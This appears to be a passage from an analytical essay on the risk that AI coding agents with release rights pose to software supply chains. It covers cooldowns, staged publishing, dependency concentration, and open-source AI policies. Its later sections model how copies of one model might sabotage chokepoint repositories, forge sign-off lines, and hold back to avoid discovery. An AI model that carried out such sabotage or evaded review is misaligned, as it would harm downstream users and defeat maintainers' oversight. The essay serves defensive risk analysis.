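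That July, Dependabot began waiting three days before proposing a new release, unless a project's maintainers chose otherwise (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). This must have extended the protection to far more projects than had opted in. But Dependabot only proposes updates. A developer who runs an install command herself gets whatever version her package manager allows, which may have been published ten minutes earlier.

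Security updates are exempt from the delay because it is dangerous to wait when a known flaw needs fixing. Several commenters on Brockmeier's article pointed out that a malicious maintainer could also mark a release as urgent. Another replied that a public security notice would draw attention to the malware. Both points seem right, and an agent working under a maintainer's name would face the same trade-off between getting a release installed quickly and avoiding attention.

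### Staged publishing

npm's staged publishing, in which a maintainer has to approve each new version before anyone can install it, is closer to vetting than to delay. A project can restrict its pipeline to staging, and npm will then reject any attempt by that pipeline to publish directly, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026).

Since September, npm maintainers can approve a version only after an automatic malware scan has finished, which adds a check that does not depend on them (GitHub, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). Each pipeline that a project registers can stage versions by default but needs separate permission to publish directly, which GitHub recommends not granting.

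The wait ends when the maintainer approves the release, so it can be very short. No outside users run the staged version during the wait, so staging can't lead to a discovery like Freund's. It also would not have stopped Jia Tan, because he was a maintainer and would have approved his own release.

### If everyone waits

One objection to cooldowns is that if everybody waits seven days, nobody runs the new version during those days, and the attack merely begins on the eighth. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (Paterson, 2026) adds the moral objection that people who wait are using those who don't as unpaid testers, who get hacked in their place.

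According to Brockmeier, Woodruff answers that security companies and registries look for malware as soon as it appears and have strong incentives to find it first. He also thinks some people will always want the newest version. The record supports him for attacks that are easy to detect. Socket's scanner flagged the malicious dependency in the Axios attack within minutes, and would have done so even if every user had been waiting.

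The answer is much weaker for xz, because a user, Freund, found that backdoor rather than a company's scanner. He had installed the new version and noticed that logins were slow. If everyone running Debian unstable had waited an extra month, he would probably have noticed this a month later, and the delay would have protected nobody. Waiting therefore gives scanners time to catch malware they can recognize, but it can be self-defeating against a well-hidden backdoor, which may go unnoticed until people run it.

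Paterson would rather have registries delay new versions for everyone, including people who never configure anything. In an upload queue, a registry would accept a new version and hold it for some days so that scanners and volunteers could examine it before anyone else could install it. The queue would also make stolen credentials less useful to an attacker, because the real maintainer would get a notice about a queued version she had not made. Users of one Ruby package server, gem.coop, can already choose a similar delay by using its cooldown address, which provides new versions 48 hours late.

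Woodruff agrees that queues would be better but doubts that registries can end instant publication now that developers expect it. One commenter said that a developer who maintains several small libraries, each depending on the last, would have to wait through the queue for each one before using her own new feature. The notice to the maintainer may be the best part of the idea, but it would not help if her own agent had put harmful code into a release she was expecting.

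### Software without a waiting period

A lot of software reaches people with no such layer. Users anywhere can install a new version from npm, PyPI or RubyGems within seconds of publication, and only their own settings can delay it. Some languages' tools don't have those settings yet. Nesbitt found that cooldowns were still under discussion for the Go, PHP and Dart tools, and he found no discussion at all for Maven and Gradle, which are used for Java, or for Swift's package manager.

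The maker of a self-updating program usually decides when it updates. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, now waits two hours before automatically updating an extension. That delay would have been long enough to avoid the package that Mythos 5 uploaded, but the malicious Axios release stayed up for nearly three hours. The delay also doesn't apply to new installations, manual updates, or extensions from a few trusted publishers, including Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI.

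Hosted services give users the least protection of this kind. Someone who opens a web application gets whatever version the company's servers are running at that moment, and can't stay on an older one. Some companies send a new version to a small share of users first, which delays it for the rest, but the company decides whether to do this. If it deploys every change as soon as it is merged, a harmful change can reach all users within minutes.

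Nobody has published a count of where agents with release rights work, and one would be hard to make because local agents act under their users' names. They probably work mostly where releases reach users without a waiting period. Developers use agents to build web services and to maintain packages on npm and PyPI, and the best-documented case of an agent platform with far too much access is that of LiteLLM, which publishes on PyPI. A distribution's slow path to a stable release protects people from an agent only if they get the agent's project through that distribution. Many libraries are available both from a registry and through a distribution, and people who install them straight from the registry in effect test them for Debian stable users, usually without knowing it.

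## How few repositories reach most software, and whether agents work in them

The harm an agent could do with release rights depends on how much other software uses the repository it works in. Most published packages have no other package depending on them, while a few hundred support a large share of everything else.

### Who depends on what

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped npm as it stood in April 2018, when it had 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers, meaning accounts that could publish. The paper measured each package's reach, the number of other packages that need it directly or indirectly. If a calendar package uses a date library that uses a text library, the text library has a reach of two.

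An average package reached about 230 others. Each of the top five reached between 134,774 and 166,086, or 20% to 25% of the registry. Publishing rights were concentrated too, with some people maintaining more than a hundred packages. Each of 391 maintainers could affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 accounts together reached over half of npm. The researchers found those 20 by repeatedly adding the account that extended the combined reach most, a method that might miss a smaller group with the same reach.

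These figures overstate what one bad release would do. Many of the packages in the count have no users, and a project with a lock file, which records the exact versions it uses, stays on the old version until someone updates it. On the other hand, reach doesn't measure popularity with the public, and a program that no package depends on can still be on millions of machines.

Newer studies measured different things, so they can't show whether npm has become more concentrated since 2018. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) traced known security flaws through the registry and found one that affected 24,882 packages. That is far below the reach of the top five in 2018, but the study covered only published flaws, which may not be in the packages with the greatest reach. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025) compared ten ecosystems and found that JavaScript projects declared an average of 30.9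 direct dependencies, compared with 4.2 for Python projects and 5.4 for projects using Maven, a Java tool.

Dependencies on PyPI, Python's package registry, are also concentrated in a small share of packages. *PyPitfall* (2025) examined 378,573 PyPI packages and found only 57,767 packages anywhere in their dependency trees, so at least about 85% of the packages examined were not needed by any other. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) covered 718,750 packages and attributed about 80% of the total impact in its model to 0.1% of them, roughly 720 packages.

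The 80% comes from Tsakpinis and colleagues' model of how better or worse maintenance of one package spreads to the packages that depend on it, not from a count of machines. They also found only a weak-to-moderate correlation (0.31) between a package's download rank and its rank by structural importance, so an attacker who wanted to reach many machines would choose a rather different list of 720.

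There seems to be no comparable count for Linux distributions. *criticality score*, a variant of the ranking tool described below, collects dependents from Debian, Arch, Nix and Gentoo, but a single figure for all four would be hard to interpret because the same library can matter much more in one distribution than in another.

### One patch between xz and sshd

The xz backdoor could reach sshd, the remote-login program, only where a distribution had modified sshd. Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had patched it to use libsystemd, a library that lets sshd tell systemd when it is ready. Libsystemd used liblzma, the xz library that contained the backdoor. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* notes that Arch, Gentoo and NixOS did not apply the sshd patch, so on those systems liblzma could not reach sshd through libsystemd.

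Nearly every Linux system had xz, but only some had this route into remote logins. A dependency count based on the original source of sshd would have missed the connection, and one based on Debian's packages would have included it without showing that it depended on one small convenience. Someone had to read the distributions' patches to see how much an attacker could gain by controlling xz. A coding agent working in the xz repository would not find this in the project's files, though a capable model might have the information from other sources.

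Jia Tan could soon have had a second route, through the Linux kernel. The kernel contains its own copy of xz's decompression code, and on 20 March 2024 Lasse Collin proposed listing Jia Tan alongside himself as a maintainer of that copy. Freund reported the backdoor eight days later. Rights in one repository can lead to a maintainer role in a more important one, and dependency counts don't measure this.

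### How a criticality ranking works

Defenders can't examine every project, so they need a way to choose. The best-known ranking is the criticality score, which began in a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Securing Critical Projects WG's *Open Source Project Criticality Score (Beta)* defines it as a number from 0 (least critical) to 1 (most critical). The scoring tool collects "signals" about a project, including the number of contributors, how often they commit and how many organizations they come from (OpenSSF, 2023), and the number of other projects that depend on it.

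A formula by the programmer Rob Pike converts each signal S to a value between 0 and 1:

log(1 + S) / log(1 + max(S, T))

T is a threshold above which a higher signal does not raise the score. The score is the weighted average of these values, and users can change both the weights and the thresholds. In the sample output of *Open Source Project Criticality Score (Beta)*, one project has 454,393 dependents, which gives a value of 0.99 with a threshold of 500,000. A project with 5,000 dependents, about 1% as many, would get 0.65. The logarithm keeps a few very widely used projects from making all the others look negligible, but it also means that a small difference in score can represent a huge difference in reach.

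A more serious problem for the question of agents is that the score rises with the number of contributors. This makes sense for measuring a project's influence, but it lowers the rank of projects like xz, which had a great many dependents and one or two active developers. If the top-ranked projects have plenty of reviewers, that is partly because the formula favors projects with many contributors.

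In *Apples and apples?*, OpenSSF (2022) computed criticality scores for 1,342 of the 1,833 packages in Census II, a list based on scans of software that companies run, to see whether the two approaches agreed. It concluded that a general algorithm for criticality is "anything but straightforward". One reason is that the score counts only open-source dependents, so a library's score doesn't rise when a bank uses it in its own software.

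### Are the chokepoints better watched?

A skeptic could reasonably object that this concentration makes commit rights in an average repository of little use to an attacker, because hardly anyone would receive the harmful code. Few repositories are worth attacking, and people presumably watch those more closely.

The part about average repositories is right, but having so few chokepoints also helps defenders. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that vetting every release of the top 300 npm packages would halve the number of unvetted packages an average installation relies on. They also estimated that checking one new release of each of the top 400 would mean reading more than 100,000 changed lines. At a guess of 200 lines an hour, that would take one person about 500 hours, or three months. The work would have to be repeated for each round of releases, but an industry that depends on these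 packages could afford it.

It is less clear whether people watch them closely now. In 2018 the 5,000 most popular npm packages had an average of 2.83 maintainers (people with publishing rights), compared with 1.35 for packages in general, so many popular packages could still have had just one. Each maintainer can normally release alone. Unless a project requires two of them to agree, adding a maintainer adds someone who might notice a bad release, but also another laptop with a token and perhaps an agent on it. At Axios the colleague raised the alarm only after the malicious version was out.

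Past attacks also suggest that there are many poorly guarded targets. In 2018 an attacker persuaded the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package, to hand over publishing rights. Event-stream reached 5,466 other packages, and 1,165 packages reached at least as many.

curl, the download tool, is probably close to what the skeptic has in mind. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *A human in control* (2026) that humans decide on everything the project merges. He thinks human reviewers are much better than automated ones, but adds that AI review tools now commonly find one or two more problems in a complicated change after the humans have run out. Automated tests run on every pull request. Even so, curl's contribution guide offers frequent contributors push access after several high-quality patches, and with it they can put changes straight into the repository. Jia Tan could have qualified.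 At curl he would have had a core team reading his work, whereas at xz he had Collin.

Outside services also scan some of these projects for security flaws. In the fall of 2026 curl joined a free one from Anthropic that repeatedly scans critical open-source repositories, which Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Such a scan might catch sabotage disguised as an honest mistake. It is unknown how well it would detect code that a similar model had written to avoid notice.

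Maintainers' attention is also getting scarcer in well-known projects. QEMU, which lets one computer run software made for another, has seen a sharp rise in bug reports since about March 2026. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes one account that filed 120 seemingly valid reports within minutes, and a single report of nearly 4,000 words whose importance was still hard to judge after reading. More people and programs are examining QEMU's code than ever, but the volunteers who have to assess the reports get tired. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) gives a similar account of pull requests. Godot, a game engine, isn't a chokepoint in the sense used here because few other packages depend on it, but it is large and popular and still has too few qualified reviewers.

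I therefore accept that the most prominent projects are "better watched", but I doubt that the small libraries below them are. Those libraries can have just as much reach, and few people think about them until something goes wrong.

### One model in many repositories

A human attacker has to pick a project and win its maintainer's trust, and the work is wasted if the maintainer refuses. One model may already be working in thousands of repositories because developers put it there. It can't choose which ones, but it doesn't need to if they happen to include some that much other software depends on.

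Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 chokepoint repositories, developers use agents in 30% of them, and in 2% of those 300 an agent can publish a release that nobody reviews. That makes 6 such repositories (1,000 × 0.30 × 0.02).

| Chokepoints | Agents active in | Agent can release without review in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 2% of those | 6 |
| 300 | 30% | 2% | 1.8 |
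| 1,000 | 90% | 2% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 20% | 60 |
| 300 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| 3,000 | 90% | 20% | 540 |

Because the numbers multiply, doubling any of them doubles the result, but some are more uncertain than others. Even if developers used agents in every chokepoint, the result would rise only from 6 to 20. The share with unreviewed releases matters most because it could easily be ten times higher or twenty times lower. This share covers only the chokepoints where agents work. If overworked maintainers who release alone are also the most likely to use agents, a survey of all chokepoints would underestimate it.

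The number of chokepoints depends partly on how they are defined. Roughly 720 PyPI packages account for most of the modeled impact, which suggests that 1,000 is a reasonable size for a list covering several registries. Counting repositories instead of packages would lower the number, because one repository can publish many packages, as TanStack's did. Including libraries that matter mainly in Linux distributions would raise it.

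### Which major projects accept AI-written code

Project policies are the best public evidence on whether agents work in the few repositories that reach most software, although a policy only states what a project allows. Major projects have become more permissive during 2026.

Debian's developers voted in August on eight proposals about AI. An outright ban lost to "none of the above" by 257 votes to 144. The winning proposal, recorded in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Contributors must understand, review and test what they submit, and the project encourages but does not require them to disclose AI use. The runner-up differed by asking contributors to disclose substantial AI help, and it lost to the winner by 203 votes to 148.

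One losing option bears directly on release rights because it would have required contributors to apply their cryptographic signatures themselves and to explicitly submit anything that ends up in production. The winning text says that uploading AI-generated material without appropriate human review is inconsistent with Debian's practices, but it doesn't specify who or what may operate the signing key. Developers were choosing between whole packages of rules, so the result doesn't mean they rejected the signing and submission requirements in particular.

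The Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted code, but its *AI Coding Assistants* document allows only humans to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies a contribution's legal origin. If an assistant finds a bug, a person must send the report. An honest agent will follow these instructions, but the "Signed-off-by" line is ordinary text that a disloyal agent on a developer's machine could write.

As late as September, the Linux kernel document also asked contributors to label AI-assisted patches. In July the kernel developer Jeff Layton had proposed dropping this rule, partly because it was "not universally followed". A message accompanying Brauner's patch *coding-assistants* (2026), which proposed a simpler label, mentions at least one maintainer who removed the labels before applying patches. By October contributors no longer had to declare AI use, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers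 Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). The labels were never a reliable count of AI use in the kernel, and fewer patches will now carry them.

In May, Bonzini (2026) proposed relaxing QEMU's ban on AI-generated changes, arguing that a blanket ban had been easy to maintain only while AI output was rarely usable on its own. In December the project began to accept small AI-generated changes if contributors label them, as the Russian news site OpenNET reported in *Проект QEMU разрешил приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). The developers have not yet agreed on how to handle large ones. Only humans may open pull requests or write to maintainers.

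curl accepts AI-assisted code under its normal rules, with the advice that if anyone can tell AI was involved, the contributor has more work to do. This is sensible quality control, but it also encourages contributors to leave no visible trace of an agent.

Some projects still ban or restrict AI-generated contributions. Gentoo's council banned AI-assisted contributions in 2024, and the proposed Debian ban borrowed from its policy. GCC, the compiler used to build much Linux software, declines any legally significant AI-generated contribution except test cases, under GCC's *AI Policy*. "Legally significant" refers to copyright, so the policy may not exclude a very small harmful change, such as the typo that disabled a security feature in xz.

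These policies mostly concern copyright, quality and reviewers' time, and barely address which tokens an agent can access. Thousands of small libraries have no policy at all. Still, if Linux, Debian and curl all allow AI-assisted code, 30% is not an unreasonably high guess for chokepoints in general, and it may well be too low.

The 2% is much harder to check. The figure should be close to zero for curl and the kernel if people follow the rules, since a person is supposed to decide what gets merged. In a small npm library with one maintainer, an agent releases code without review whenever the maintainer has it publish a fix she hasn't read. Nobody has measured how often this happens in widely used packages. Because people tire of approving agents' requests, I expect the figure to be above 2% among projects with a single maintainer who uses an agent, and much lower among large projects.

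### Products that update themselves

Browsers, phone apps and security programs often update themselves, so one company's release can reach millions of machines without passing through a package registry or a distribution. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

Such products are chokepoints too, but they are missing from the dependency studies above, which cover public packages. Their source is mostly private, so outsiders can't see whether a company protects its main branch, who approves releases, or what its engineers let agents do. A serious company is likely to have stricter controls than a hobby project, such as several reviewers and a gradual rollout. The examples of human review at Adobe and Nuro are little evidence either way, because neither describes how a self-updating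 program gets released.

The illustration can't be completed for these companies. A few of them could matter more than hundreds of npm packages, so leaving them out may be the largest error in any count based on public repositories.

### Copies of one model need not act alike

Six exposed repositories would not mean six attacks, partly because they probably wouldn't all use the same model. If the most popular model did 40% of the agent work, two or three of them would use it.

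Copies of one model also behave differently from each other, because they get different instructions, code and tools, and because their output is partly random. The runs in the UK AI Security Institute's tests were far more alike than the daily work of developers in unrelated projects, and even there most copies of Claude Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action.

The kind of risk depends on how closely the copies' behavior is linked. Suppose each of six copies has a 1% chance of sabotaging its project. If they behave independently, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6%. If a shared cause, such as a flaw from training, makes them all behave the same way, the chance of any attack is only 1%, but all six projects are then attacked together. The average number of attacks is the same in both cases. The second case is closer to what people fear about one model working everywhere,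 and a human attacker could hardly match it.

However, attacking everywhere at once would make discovery more likely. If six sabotaged releases each had an independent 30% chance of discovery within a month, the chance that someone would find at least one would be 1 − 0.7^6, or 88%. To keep one discovery from exposing the rest, most copies would have to hold back while one or two acted, but copies working for different developers usually have no way to agree on which ones should act.
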